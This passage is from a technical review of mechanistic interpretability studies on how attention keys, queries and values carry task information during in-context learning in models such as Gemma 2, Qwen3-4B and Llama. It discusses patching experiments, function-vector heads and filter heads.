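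Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the preference. They analyse a model with a single attention head that must distinguish two tasks. They call a demonstration ambiguous if both tasks give its output. The training loss penalizes wrong answers, long vectors at the demonstrations, and a readout that reacts steeply to those vectors. They argue that the solution with the lowest loss gives the unambiguous demonstrations of the two tasks opposite vectors and lets the readout interpolate between them. An ambiguous demonstration could come from either task, so it can't reliably supply the right vector, and attending to it only dilutes the head's weighted sum. An optimal model that beats chance therefore attends less to ambiguous demonstrations whenever a prompt contains both kinds.

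In that setting, a demonstration's input and output determine whether it is ambiguous, so its key could mark this without information from the rest of the prompt. But the theorem doesn't show that the keys do this alone. The model's attention scores may also depend on the test input.

### Symmetric key patching

To test whether the preference is in the keys, Wang and colleagues patched them in Gemma 2 2B, using 100 five-shot prompts per setting. In the past-tense version, the second and fourth demonstrations are unambiguous and the other three are ambiguous. They used the uncontextualized run, held the query at the final position fixed, and patched in two directions:

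- They replaced the keys of the three ambiguous demonstrations with keys of unambiguous ones from other prompts for the same task. All five demonstrations then had unambiguous keys.
- They replaced the keys of the two unambiguous demonstrations with ambiguous keys. All five then had ambiguous keys.

In both directions, the preference for the second and fourth demonstrations disappeared, and attention again mostly followed position.

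Replacing the ambiguous keys is the more informative of these tests. A key from another prompt might match the query poorly for some incidental reason, so overwriting the unambiguous keys could reduce the attention to them even if they carried nothing about the task. If overwriting the ambiguous keys had reduced the attention to them in the same way, the gap between the two kinds of demonstration would have widened, but it closed.

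Swapping keys between the two sets of demonstrations would be a stricter test. If "let → let" were given a key from "make → made" and vice versa, the preference should move to the first, third and fifth demonstrations. The patches Wang and colleagues report can only remove the preference, because they leave all five demonstrations with the same kind of key.

Wang and colleagues give two accounts of which heads they patched. They write that they replaced keys in all attention heads in their main text, in the caption to the results and in their general description of the method. In their appendix on this experiment, they describe a patch at the FV heads, with saved queries for those heads only. The difference hardly matters for this measurement, because the patch changes only what the final position reads. The demonstrations' residual streams stay as they were, and the FV heads keep their saved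 queries. By the formula above, the ratio of attention between two demonstrations in an FV head therefore depends on the same query and the same replaced keys in either case. Patching the other heads could change the key at the final position, and with it the total attention left for the demonstrations, but not how a head divides that attention among them. The two versions could differ much more in their effect on the model's answer, because the other heads also contribute to it.

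The experiment supports the view's claim about keys better than its claim about the query. The fixed query may not be generic, because it comes from the same prompt, and the final position had already attended to "make → made" in earlier layers. The query may therefore encode the past tense, and the unambiguous keys may attract attention because they match it. To show that a generic query is enough, an experimenter would have to use a fixed query from a different task or from a prompt without demonstrations.

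Wang and colleagues also measured only the attention weights of the FV heads in this experiment and did not report whether the patched model stopped giving past tenses. They observed the attention preference in six models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, but showed key patching only for Gemma 2 2B.

### How context sharpens the preference

Unambiguous demonstrations receive a much larger share of the attention when the demonstrations can attend to one another, as they normally do. Wang and colleagues used ten-shot past-tense prompts in which the third, sixth and ninth demonstrations were unambiguous. They report that those three received 32% of the attention when the demonstrations could not attend to one another and 61% in the ordinary run.

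An even split among the ten demonstrations would give the unambiguous ones 30%. If the percentages are shares of the attention that goes to demonstrations, an unambiguous demonstration got about 1.1 times as much as an ambiguous one without context, and 3.6 times as much with it. So in prompts of this length, the model hardly marked demonstrations as unambiguous when it processed them in isolation. This fits a two-dimensional projection of the keys in the strongest FV head, where the keys of ambiguous and unambiguous demonstrations largely overlap without context. With context, they form separate clusters, and the unambiguous keys lie closer to the queries.

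The function vector changes too. To measure what each demonstration contributes, Wang and colleagues let the final position attend only to that demonstration and the test input, and they recorded the function vector that resulted. They then fitted the full function vector as a weighted sum of these single-demonstration vectors, using the same weights for a whole batch of prompts. For the five-shot past-tense prompts, the weights were:

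| Run | 1st (ambiguous) | 2nd (unambiguous) | 3rd (ambiguous) | 4th (unambiguous) | 5th (ambiguous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontextualized | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

The last demonstration has the largest weight without context, even though it is ambiguous, but a weight close to zero with context. In their plain-language summary, Wang and colleagues describe the demonstrations as adding up small "task signals", with the clearer ones counting for more.

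Context concentrated the attention in all five ambiguous tasks. At ten shots, its normalized entropy fell from 0.983 to 0.881 for the past tense, but only from 0.992 to 0.976 for English to Japanese. On ordinary prompts, context mainly made the attention favour late positions less. For countries and capitals at ten shots, the centre of the attention moved from position 5.98 to 5.44, and the attention stayed almost evenly spread. So context sharpens attention only when some demonstrations are more informative than others.

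However, these comparisons don't isolate the keys. Letting the demonstrations attend to one another changes their keys, but it also changes what the final position reads from them in early layers, and therefore the final position's query. The rise from 32% to 61% could come from better keys, a better query or a closer match between them. In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues switched context on and off separately for attention and for values, but they switched queries and keys together.

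It is also hard to know how much the extra attention matters for the answer. Shifting attention between demonstrations changes the function vector only to the extent that their contributions differ, and Wang and colleagues found that the average function vectors from all-ambiguous and all-unambiguous prompts are similar, with a cosine similarity typically well above 0.6 and often above 0.8. Suppose, for example, that the two kinds of demonstration contribute vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8. If the unambiguous share of attention rose from 32% to 61%, the weighted sums before and after would have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Such a small change can still alter an answer, but we can't tell from the attention weights whether it does.

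### How earlier demonstrations change later ones

The idea of cutting the links between demonstrations comes from earlier work on the same model, Gemma 2 2B. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) worked out which of these links the model needs. To cut the link from position A to position B, they replaced A's keys and values with ones from a prompt of random words in the same format, but only where B reads them. B still receives information about the format, but none about the task. They cut each link in every layer and head at once.

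They started with a minimal set of links in which each demonstration stands alone. Each output can attend to its own input, and the final position can attend to the outputs and the test input. This was nearly enough for some tasks and far from enough for others. They then added the simplest set of links between demonstrations that restored most of the accuracy. The results at ten shots were:

| Task | Full model | Demonstrations separate | Links between demonstrations added |
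|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 96% | not needed |
| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Person to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Capitalize | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |

Larger models also rely on these links. With separate demonstrations, accuracy on capitalization fell from 100% to 16% in Gemma 2 9B and to 34% in Gemma 2 27B. Links between the outputs brought it back to 97% and 90%, respectively.

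Bakalova and colleagues call this step *contextualization*. It happens mostly in the lower half of the model, before heads in the middle and upper layers collect the results at the final position. The researchers also varied the source prompt to find out what information the links carry. For countries and capitals, patching the links between outputs significantly hurt performance only when the new outputs weren't capitals, while wrong capitals did little damage. So an earlier demonstration mainly gives later ones the output type, and in some tasks also the rule.

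Contextualization matters more when demonstrations are ambiguous. Bakalova and colleagues built ten-shot past-tense prompts that included seven verbs like "put", whose past tense is the same word. The full model answered 95% correctly, but accuracy fell to 56% when the demonstrations were kept separate, and most of the errors were copies of the test input. A larger set of links, including some through the separators, brought accuracy to 90%.

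There are two ways in which the links could help. The ambiguous demonstrations might take up information from the unambiguous ones and come to represent the past tense instead of copying. Or the unambiguous demonstrations might change in response to the ambiguous ones, so that they can override them. To decide between these, Bakalova and colleagues patched the keys and values at the outputs of one kind of demonstration, where the final position reads them. The source prompts contained only ambiguous or only unambiguous demonstrations:

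| Demonstrations patched | Source prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 90% |
| Ambiguous | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Ambiguous | All unambiguous | 94% |
| Unambiguous | All ambiguous | 2% |
| Unambiguous | All unambiguous | 46% |

Erasing whatever the ambiguous demonstrations had taken up did not reduce accuracy, so the model does not depend on correcting them. The fall to 2% is unsurprising, because that patch removes all direct evidence of the past tense from the outputs that the final position reads. The drop by half to 46% is more informative, because the patched demonstrations still show the past tense. They come from prompts in which nothing was ambiguous, so a demonstration like "make → made" must contain something extra when ambiguous demonstrations come before it.

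This suggests a better version of the key view, in which a demonstration's key both describes the demonstration and marks it as more informative than those before it. That would explain why the preference in Gemma 2 2B is weak without context and strong with it. But Bakalova and colleagues patched keys and values together here, so the extra information could equally be in the values.

Bakalova and colleagues patched the keys alone on ordinary prompts, and the result seems to count against the view. They replaced the keys at the demonstrations' outputs with keys from other prompts for the same task, only where the final position attends to them. At ten shots, accuracy on countries and capitals went from 80% to 81%, and across all five tasks and both prompt lengths it never changed by more than 4 percentage points. Patching the queries in this way had just as little effect. They conclude that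 the final position gets the task from these outputs only through the values.

That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The source and target prompts demonstrated the same task, so a key that encodes "country to capital" would have been replaced by another key that encodes it. The patch also used prompts in which no demonstration was more informative than another. The experiment does rule out that success depends on matching the test input to particular demonstrations, such as attending to "France → Paris" because the test input is "Spain". This is consistent with a generic query, since the keys of any valid demonstration seem to work equally well. Testing whether the keys carry the task would require source keys from a different task.

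### Changing one demonstration's sentence

The most direct evidence that keys affect the answer comes from sentence classification with made-up labels. Gao and Gao took prompts with six demonstrations, three for each class, and replaced the sentence in one demonstration with a sentence of the other class. They left the label unchanged, so "foo" might now follow a complaint instead of a compliment. In Qwen3-4B, this lowered the margin by an average of 2.87 nats over 176 prompts, so the odds of the correct label fell by a factor of about 18.

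They then left the original sentences in place and copied only the label tokens' keys in layers 21–29 from the changed prompt. This lowered the margin by 2.35 nats, or 82% of the full effect. The label token is the same word in both prompts, so the difference in its keys must come from the sentence before it. This result wasn't guaranteed in advance, as it would be if the labels had been exchanged and the label tokens' keys and values patched at every layer. The final position could have read the class directly from the sentence's own tokens, which differ between the prompts.

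The figure of 2.35 is in some doubt, however, because Gao and Gao attribute it to the keys in their text, but their table of effects lists the same number for a patch of keys and values together. A smaller experiment separates keys from values more clearly in the eight sharpest *reader heads*, which attend from the final position to label tokens whose class matches the test input and copy their labels. Patching only the keys in these heads changed the margin by −0.55 nats, and patching only the values changed it by +0.10, so the effect in these heads clearly runs through the keys. But there are about ninety reader heads, and the keys in these eight account for only 19% of the full effect.

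Gao and Gao also checked that the result depends on the class and not the particular words. They replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length, which changed the margin by 0.08 nats, with a confidence interval that includes zero. No patch from that prompt had an effect of more than 0.06 nats. The key may well contain other details of the sentence, but those details didn't affect the answer.

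The evidence from the other two models is weaker. Over 432 prompts, the sentence swap changed the margin by −0.33 nats in SmolLM3 and −0.23 in Llama-3.2-3B. For Llama, Gao and Gao patched the label tokens in one band of layers at a time:

| Layers patched in Llama-3.2-3B | Change in margin (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0–6 | −0.02 |
| 7–13 | −0.15 |
| 14–20 | −0.15 |
| 21–27 | −0.04 |

They explain this pattern by timing. In the early layers, the model hasn't yet written the class into the label token, and by the last layers the reader heads have already used it. The effects of the middle bands add up to more than the whole effect, so they must overlap. This patch replaced keys and values together, so it shows that the information is in the label tokens but doesn't show whether it is in their keys.

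In these experiments, each key contains the class of one sentence, which is only part of the task. To answer, the model also needs the label that goes with each class, and when Gao and Gao exchanged the labels throughout a prompt, the values rather than the keys carried the effect. A rule such as "complaints get bar" exists only in the pairing of keys with values across the demonstrations, not in any single key.

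The model also has to classify by the right property. The same sentences could be sorted by sentiment in one prompt and by topic in another. If the keys at the label tokens encoded sentiment in the first prompt and topic in the second, they would carry a good part of the task. If they encoded both properties in both prompts, the model would have to select the relevant property through the query. Replacing a sentence with one from the other class can't distinguish these cases.

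The query also cannot be generic in this kind of task. For a reader head to prefer the labels that follow complaints, its query has to encode that the test sentence is a complaint. If the query were the same for every test sentence, the head would attend to both classes in the same way and have no valid basis for favouring either label. The past-tense task doesn't require a specific query, because "make → made" is informative whatever the test verb is. The view that the keys are informative and the query is fixed may therefore fit tasks with one rule for all inputs better than it fits classification.

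### How the class gets into the key

A label token such as "foo" says nothing about the sentence before it, so attention has to bring the class there. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found about twenty heads in layers 10–23 that do this, which they call *writer heads*. The process has three steps:

1. At the label token, a writer head attends back to the words of that demonstration's sentence.
2. It adds a vector that represents the sentence's class to the label token's residual stream.
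3. In a later layer, a reader head's key matrix turns this residual stream into a key, which now depends on the class.

This is K-composition, as in an induction head, except that the earlier heads supply the class of a whole sentence rather than the identity of one token.

The writer heads add the class along a single direction, $u$, which is specific to the task and the same for both labels. One dimension is enough for two classes, since a sentence can push the residual stream either way along it. No single writer accounts for more than 5% of the effect, while the top twenty together account for 64–92%. Gao and Gao found that replacing the outputs of six named writers with their averages did no more damage than doing the same to six random heads from the same layers. The evidence for this step therefore comes from the group and the direction it writes, not from any particular head.

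The class also has to build up over several layers. In SmolLM3, Gao and Gao added $u$ to the label tokens by hand, on prompts whose classes the model doesn't pick up by itself. They also adjusted the representation of the test sentence's class. With the same total amount of $u$ each time, the margin rose as follows:

| Amount of $u$ | All at layer 16 | Spread over layers 12, 14, 16 and 18 |
|---|---|---|
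| Natural | +0.37 | +0.56 |
| Double | +0.20 | +0.69 |

Gao and Gao take this as a sign that each layer reads and changes the output of earlier layers, much as contextualization does between demonstrations. A simpler possible explanation is that a large push at one layer takes the residual stream outside the range that later layers can handle, which would account for the worse results when the push was doubled.

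Adding keys by hand also tests whether they are enough. Some rules, such as word parity or the third letter of a word, never work as classes in these prompts, however many demonstrations there are. On parity prompts, where the model is at chance, Gao and Gao added $u$ to the label tokens of the test input's class and also at the final position, and accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. Adding it to the wrong class's label tokens made the answers worse, and adding it only to the label tokens or only at the final position had almost no effect. So on these prompts, marking the right class in the keys helped little unless the query changed too.

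## The view that the final position's query carries the task

On this view, the model uses the final position, which has access to the whole prompt, to compute what information to retrieve from the earlier tokens, and the query carries the result. The keys only describe their own tokens. The key at "Peach" reflects that a peach is a fruit whether the task given later in the prompt is to find a fruit or something round, and the query determines which property matters.

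Dividing the work this way makes sense for two reasons. A token's key cannot depend on later tokens, so a general description of the token is useful in more cases than one made for a single task. Keys would also have to carry the task at every demonstration, whereas a single query is enough because it is compared with all of them.

A toy head shows how this would work. Its keys have two coordinates, one for fruit and one for vehicles. The key is (3, 0) at "Peach", (0, 3) at "Bus" and (0, 0) at "Pen". The queries already include the scaling by $\sqrt{d}$.

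| Query | Keys | Weight on Peach | Weight on Bus | Weight on Pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit (1, 0) | Unchanged | 0.91 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Vehicle (0, 1) | Unchanged | 0.045 | 0.91 | 0.045 |
| Sum of both (1, 1) | Unchanged | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Fruit (1, 0) | Peach and Pen exchanged | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.91 |

The keys are the same in the first three rows and contain no information about the task. If real heads work like this, a query saved from one prompt should apply the same criterion to a different set of keys in another prompt.

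### Filter heads

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and found heads that behave much like the toy head. A typical prompt contains the list "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and an instruction to find the fruit, and ends with "Answer:". The source prompt has a different criterion and a different list.

To find the heads, they trained the mask on 1,024 examples. The training objective rewarded a high logit for the item that fits the source's criterion and low logits for the other items, with a penalty that kept the number of heads small. The mask selected 79 heads, called the *filter heads*, which are fewer than 2% of the model's total and mostly in the middle layers. The objective had no term for attention, but the selected heads, taken together, attend to the items that meet the criterion.

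Sen Sharma and colleagues then patched the queries of these 79 heads on 512 prompts that the model normally answers correctly. They counted a patch as successful if the model ranked the right item first among those listed:

| Criterion | Success rate | Change in the item's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of object | 0.863 | +9.03 |
| A person's profession | 0.836 | +7.33 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 | +7.02 |
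| A person's nationality | 0.504 | +5.04 |
| Rhyme with a given word | 0.041 | +0.65 |

They had selected the heads using only kinds of objects, so the result for professions shows that the same heads also handle quite different criteria. The failure on rhymes shows that these heads don't select by sound, but other heads might still use queries to find rhymes.

The middling results for nationalities and landmarks seem to come partly from the keys, since a query can select by nationality only if the keys already contain it. When the prompt began with an instruction to recall the people's nationalities, the success rate rose from 0.504 to 0.625. A similar line for landmarks raised the rate from 0.576 to 0.670.

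The patched query might encode an answer rather than a criterion. If the source prompt's answer was "Plum", a query that encoded plums would match "Apple" better than "Watch", and the model would pick the fruit even if the query didn't encode the category "fruit". To rule this out, Sen Sharma and colleagues used source prompts that asked for a kind of item that wasn't in the list. The success rate was still 0.80.

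The queries contain some information besides the criterion. When a patch failed, the model sometimes chose the item in the same place in the list as the source prompt's answer. Averaging the query over source prompts with the answer in different places raised success rates by 7 to 10 percentage points. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that filter heads in earlier layers find the source's answer before those in later layers form their queries, so the later queries can include the answer's position.

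They also added the queries for two criteria, as in the third row of the toy example. The target list contained one item that met either criterion, and the model chose it in 65% of cases. This follows from how a head computes scores, since $(q_1 + q_2)\cdot k = q_1 \cdot k + q_2 \cdot k$. An item that met both criteria should therefore score higher than an item that met one, whereas "or" treats the two items the same.

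Patching queries for kinds of objects worked in three models, succeeding in 82–86% of cases in Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using each model's own filter heads. In Gemma 2 27B, Sen Sharma and colleagues also moved queries between prompts in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai, and the success rate was between 76% and 85% for every pair of languages.

### Whether the model needs these heads

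A successful patch shows that the queries can change the answer, but the model might normally find the item by other means. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore restricted the filter heads so that the last token could attend only to the start of the prompt. Accuracy on picking an object fell from 100% to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when they did the same to 79 random heads. They repeated this for other tasks, with heads selected separately for each one:

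| Task | Filter heads restricted | Random heads restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the matching item | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Pick its letter (multiple choice) | 0.4% | 100% |
| Pick the first match | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Pick the last match | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| State whether there is a match | 98.6% | 99.2% |

So the model depends on filter heads to select an item, but has another way of counting or detecting matches. The evidence that the criterion is in the queries comes from the patch, because the restriction removes everything a head would have copied from the list, regardless of why it attended there.

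FV heads behave differently. Patching the queries of 79 FV heads succeeded in only 0.2% of cases, and restricting those heads left accuracy at 88.3%. Only 7 heads belonged to both groups. These results don't rule out the query view for FV heads, the heads most closely tied to in-context learning, because the prompts had no demonstrations, while the procedure for finding FV heads uses prompts that do. The queries of FV heads could be important when there are demonstrations to attend to, even though they don't select fruit from a list.

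### Exchanging two keys under a patched query

Sen Sharma and colleagues also ran the experiment in the fourth row of the toy example, which changes the keys as well as the query. Suppose the patched query comes from a prompt about fruit and the target prompt asks for a vehicle. They swap the keys of the fruit and an item that is neither a fruit nor a vehicle, such as "Peach" and "Pen", and leave the values in place. If the query selects by a property in the keys, the head should now attend to "Pen" and copy it.

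The model ranked the unrelated item first in 432 of 552 examples (78.3%), and that item's logit rose by 8.3 on average. Without the exchange, the patched query would usually have made the model choose the fruit. So the query supplies the criterion, and the keys indicate which item meets it.

This is strong evidence for the division of work that the view proposes, but the order of the prompt partly guarantees it. The question comes after the list, so the causal mask keeps the criterion out of the items' keys, which can only describe the items. When the question comes first, the model relies much less on the filter heads' queries. In the image experiments, where Gandikota and colleagues moved the request for a shape by patching queries, the question also came after the image.

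More importantly, the filter-head prompts state the criterion in an instruction, such as "Find the fruit", so the model doesn't have to infer the task from demonstrations. In a few-shot prompt, every demonstration contains evidence about the task, so its key can reflect the task before the model reaches the final position. Filter heads show that a query can carry a criterion, but not that it does so during in-context learning.

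*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) studies something closer to a task, but it also uses instructions. Its prompts are requests for programs, such as a C++ check for whether a word is a palindrome or a Python check for repeated characters. A learned mask selected 122 heads in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct that could transfer the requested check to a prompt in the other programming language. The patch copied the heads' outputs at the last token, not their queries, so it can't separate the effect of the queries from that of the information the heads retrieve.

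### Queries from corrupted few-shot prompts

Wang and colleagues patched queries in prompts with demonstrations. Their symmetric key patching had used a query from the same prompt, so it did not show whether the keys of unambiguous demonstrations would attract attention under any query. To find out what the query contributes, they took it from a corrupted copy of the prompt. They replaced all the demonstrations with demonstrations of an unrelated task in one version, and only the test input in the other. They patched these queries into every head in a run on the original prompt, and measured how the FV heads divided their attention and how well the function vector worked.

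On most ambiguous tasks, queries from prompts with unrelated demonstrations shifted attention from the unambiguous demonstrations to the ambiguous ones, while queries from prompts with a different test input mainly reduced the total attention to the demonstrations. Corrupting the demonstrations also damaged the function vector more than changing the test input did.

The softmax shows how these two effects can come apart. Write the score of demonstration $i$ as $c + r_i$, where $c$ is the same for all demonstrations. The share of the demonstrations' attention that goes to $i$ is then

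$$\frac{e^{c + r_i}}{\sum_j e^{c + r_j}} = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

which doesn't depend on $c$. Suppose two demonstrations have scores of 1 and 0, and the attention sink has a score of 2. The demonstrations get 33% of the attention and divide it 73 to 27. If a new query lowers both of their scores by 1, they get only 16% but still divide it 73 to 27. Replacing the test input acts mostly like this change in $c$, while replacing the demonstrations changes the differences between the $r_i$.

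The weakened preference for unambiguous demonstrations is evidence against a fully generic query. The keys in these runs came from the original prompt, so they still carried any marks the model had given those demonstrations. If those marks attracted attention under any query, a query from an unrelated task should have kept the preference. The final position needs some information from the demonstrations before its query matches the right keys.

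The number of changed tokens can't explain all of the results, although replacing ten demonstrations changes far more of the prompt than replacing one test input and might therefore disturb the query more. Wang and colleagues point to the capitalization task, where the pattern is reversed: replacing the test input distorted the preference more and did more damage to the function vector. The number of changed tokens could still contribute to the result on the other tasks.

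They take the reversal to mean that, in this task, the test input itself helps to identify the right demonstrations. Capitalisation may be the cue, since the unambiguous demonstrations start from lower-case words ("indigo → Indigo") and the ambiguous ones from words that already have a capital ("Jupiter → Jupiter"). A lower-case test input looks like the unambiguous inputs, so a query that simply matched similar words would match those inputs more strongly. In the past-tense task, a test verb such as "swim" is no more like "make" than like "let".

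Tasks with unambiguous demonstrations showed no general pattern. For countries and capitals, replacing the test input reduced both attention to the demonstrations and the quality of the function vector more reliably than corrupting the demonstrations did. For ordinary past-tense prompts, the demonstrations mattered more. Results for athletes and their sports, and for parks and their countries, varied between settings. In some cases neither corruption caused a clear drop, which suggests that either the demonstrations or the test input alone could supply enough information.

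The result for countries is compatible with earlier work that appears to contradict it if the query has to reflect that the test input is a country but not which country it is. Bakalova and colleagues found that accuracy barely changed when they replaced queries with ones from other prompts for the same task, but those prompts also ended in a country.

### Queries from prompts with a different rule

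An unrelated task differs from the original in many ways. Its demonstrations may involve other kinds of words, another language and another type of output, as well as a different rule. If the query carries the task, changing the rule alone should be enough to disrupt it. Wang and colleagues tried this in an exploratory experiment with Gemma 2 2B. They kept the test input and rearranged the demonstrations' inputs $x$ and outputs $y$ in the source prompt. For the past tense, the changes amount to something like this:

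| Source demonstrations | Example |
|---|---|
| Original rule, $x \to y$ | make → made |
| Inputs only, $x \to x$ | make → make |
| Outputs only, $y \to y$ | made → made |
| Outputs that belong to other inputs | make → swam |
| Reversed, $y \to x$ | made → make |
| Input with another task's output | make → Paris |
| Another task's input with $y$ | France → made |
| Another task entirely | France → Paris |

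They again patched the queries from these prompts into the original prompt. On most tasks, several of the altered rules worked about as well as the original one. Queries from $x \to x$, $y \to y$ and $y \to x$ prompts often gave a division of attention and a function-vector accuracy within a few percentage points of the original, and sometimes did slightly better.

The $x \to x$ result is especially hard to reconcile with the view that the query carries the task. In several of the ambiguous tasks, copying the input is the rival reading that the model has to rule out. If the query specified the rule, a query formed after "make → make", which demonstrates copying, should not favour "make → made" over "let → let", since only the second is consistent with copying. Yet such queries often led the FV heads to attend to nearly the same demonstrations as before.

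Wang and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations only have to bring the query into a suitable region of the model's representations. A prompt full of English verbs might do this whatever rule the demonstrations apply to them. That would also explain why unrelated demonstrations weaken the preference while altered rules often leave it intact. On this reading, what the query carries is closer to the task's subject matter than to its rule.

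The query could still contain information about the rule despite this result. The patched prompt keeps its original keys and values, and its demonstrations all follow the past tense or are at least consistent with it. The FV heads could therefore collect a good past-tense vector even if the query guided them only roughly. The prompt has no demonstrations that show copying and rule out the past tense, so a query for copying has no clear alternative to attend to.

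A prompt with conflicting demonstrations would test whether the query determines which ones the heads attend to. Half of the demonstrations could show the past tense ("make → made") and half copying ("take → take"). If a query patched in from a past-tense prompt made the heads attend to the first half, and one from a copying prompt made them attend to the second, the query would be carrying the rule. This would be the few-shot version of the filter-head experiment, where the target list always contains an item that fits the source prompt's criterion.

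The two sets of results also concern different kinds of information. "Fruit" and "vehicle" are properties of single items, which a key can represent directly, whereas "past tense" is a relation between an input and an output. Even if the query carried this rule, it could select demonstrations by it only if their keys represented the relation too.

### The class of the test input

In classification, the query has to carry the test sentence's class, which the demonstrations' keys can't supply. Gao and Gao traced where this information comes from in Qwen3-4B.

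A test sentence of the other class changes the margin by −1.33 nats, and the attention outputs of layers 21–29 at the final position carried −1.10 nats of that change. The two heads from the holding experiment, in layers 22 and 23, carried 40% of the full effect, mostly by changing later queries, while random pairs of heads from the same layers carried less than 0.05 nats. Gao and Gao call the two heads' output the *query code*.

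One might expect the query code to be the same direction as $u$, which represents the sentence's class at the label tokens. In fact the two are almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.07. A head can still match them because it transforms each side with its own matrix. If the keys of the two classes differ by $\Delta k$, then, leaving aside rotation and normalization, the difference between their scores is

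$$\frac{(W_Q x_t)\cdot \Delta k}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{x_t \cdot (W_Q^{\top} \Delta k)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For a reader head to favour one class, the residual stream $x_t$ at the final position has to point along that head's own direction $W_Q^{\top}\Delta k$, which need not resemble $u$. Gao and Gao found that the directions of the readers in layers 24–29 together contain 64% of the squared length of what the two heads write, compared with 4% for a random subspace of the same size. So the two heads write largely in the directions to which the readers' queries respond.

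The effect is concentrated in two heads only in Qwen3-4B. In SmolLM3 no pair of heads accounts for 40% of the effect, and in Llama-3.2-3B the computation is spread over layers 10 to 27. A later search in Llama found eight heads that play this role and attend to the test sentence. Removing all eight lowered the margin by 0.50 nats with rare words as labels and by 0.15 nats with symbols, while removing random heads had almost no effect.

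The query code supports only part of the query view. It represents the class of the test sentence but not which label goes with that class. In the two-class prompts, a change of code means the test sentence is a complaint instead of a compliment, while the task stays the same.

The code could still depend on the task if it represented only the property that the demonstrations sort by. An experimenter could test this by placing the same test sentence after two sets of demonstrations, one that sorts by sentiment and one that sorts by topic, and swapping the queries between the two prompts.

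### A repeat signal that opens the read

The query also affects whether the model reads the demonstrations. Gao and Gao noticed that Qwen3-4B retrieves the right label only about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, but 60–80% of the time with two and 96% with six. Retrieval depends on whether any label in the prompt occurs more than once. Even a label that appears only once can be retrieved if other labels repeat.

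They studied this with pairs of four-demonstration prompts. In one prompt, the labels "foo" and "bar" each appear twice. In the other, the last two labels are new words, so all four differ. The residual streams at the final position differ along a direction $g$, which separated every held-out pair. Sixteen heads in layers 1–9, which attend from a label to earlier copies of it, supply about half of this difference. Heads in layers 20–23 then copy the signal from the label tokens to the final position. Patching those heads' values carried 93–100% of the signal, while patching their keys carried at most 10%. The information therefore starts at the demonstrations, reaches the final position through values, and can then enter the queries of later heads.

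When no label repeats, the reader heads mostly attend to the attention sink and copy no label. One strong reader in layer 29 puts 91% of its attention there. Gao and Gao added $g$ at the final position of such prompts, at the strength the model itself uses. In three strong readers, this lowered the sink's score relative to the score of the matching labels by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 nats, which multiplies the ratio of attention on a matching label to attention on the sink by about 6, 26 and 38. A random direction of the same length changed the scores by at most 0.2.

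The gap between matching and non-matching labels also widened, but only by 0.34 to 0.48 nats. So the signal mainly makes the heads attend to labels instead of the sink, and has less effect on which labels they attend to. Its effect resembles the common shift $c$ in the scores more than a change in the $r_i$. The same signal can work for sentiment, topic or any other classification because it reflects repetition, not the rule.

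To test whether the signal affects the answer through the readers' queries, Gao and Gao removed the sixteen early heads' contribution, added $g$ at layer 23, and then removed $g$ from the input to the queries of twenty reader heads while leaving it everywhere else. On prompts with four different labels, the margin changed as follows, relative to the intact run:

| Intervention | Normal strength | Double strength |
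|---|---|---|
| Signal added | +0.58 | +0.90 |
| Signal added, but removed from the readers' queries | +0.43 | +0.61 |
| Signal added, random direction removed from the queries | +0.58 | +0.92 |

They conclude that a quarter to a third of the effect passes through these queries. The share is slightly higher after accounting for the early heads. Removing the early heads' contribution alone raised the margin by 0.15 nats, so the signal itself added 0.43 and 0.75 nats. The queries account for 35% and 39% of those amounts.

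That figure may still be too low. In the strong reader in layer 29, the signal reduced attention to the sink from 91% to 37%, and removing $g$ from the queries raised it only to 51%. A signal added at the final position can't change the keys of earlier tokens, so the whole shift must have passed through this head's query, unless removing the early heads' contribution also changed its attention. The layers between 23 and 29 probably turn part of the signal into other directions, which also reach the query but aren't removed with $g$.

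Gao and Gao looked for other routes but found no clear one. Removing $g$ from every head's queries in layers 23–35 had no more effect than removing it from the twenty readers, and removing it from the inputs to the feed-forward networks had no more effect than removing a random direction. They leave open whether the rest of the effect passes through the readers' queries in a form they didn't remove or through many other heads that each respond weakly. In the other two models, removing $g$ from the readers' queries undid 12–46% of the effect in SmolLM3 and 37–79% in Llama, depending on the strength of the signal.

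Gao and Gao also trained a small model, with 3.4 million parameters, from scratch to classify artificial sentences from demonstrations, and the results suggest why such a signal develops. When the demonstrated labels always predicted the answer, the model developed no repeat signal, even if its training included prompts where every label was different. They then changed the training so that demonstrations were useful only when a label repeated, and a repeat signal appeared in all four runs that learned the task. In two of these runs, pushing the final position towards the state for unrepeated labels lowered the margin from about 9 nats to 0.7 and 1.1. A random push of the same size lowered it to 7.0 and 5.8.

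## The view that the task lies in the match and in the values

When Gao and Gao marked the right class in the keys of their parity prompts, accuracy barely moved until they also changed the final position. On a third view of in-context learning, this result is typical because an attention head uses keys and queries only together. Their match determines which demonstrations the head attends to, and the values at those demonstrations supply the content.

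A simple model from the theoretical literature shows how a task can be present in a prompt without being in any one vector. Each demonstration pairs an input $x_i$ with a number $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, and the model has to apply the hidden vector $w$ to a new input. Wang and colleagues describe how a single head without a softmax can do this. It uses $x_i$ as the key, $y_i$ as the value and the test input $x_{n+1}$ as the query:

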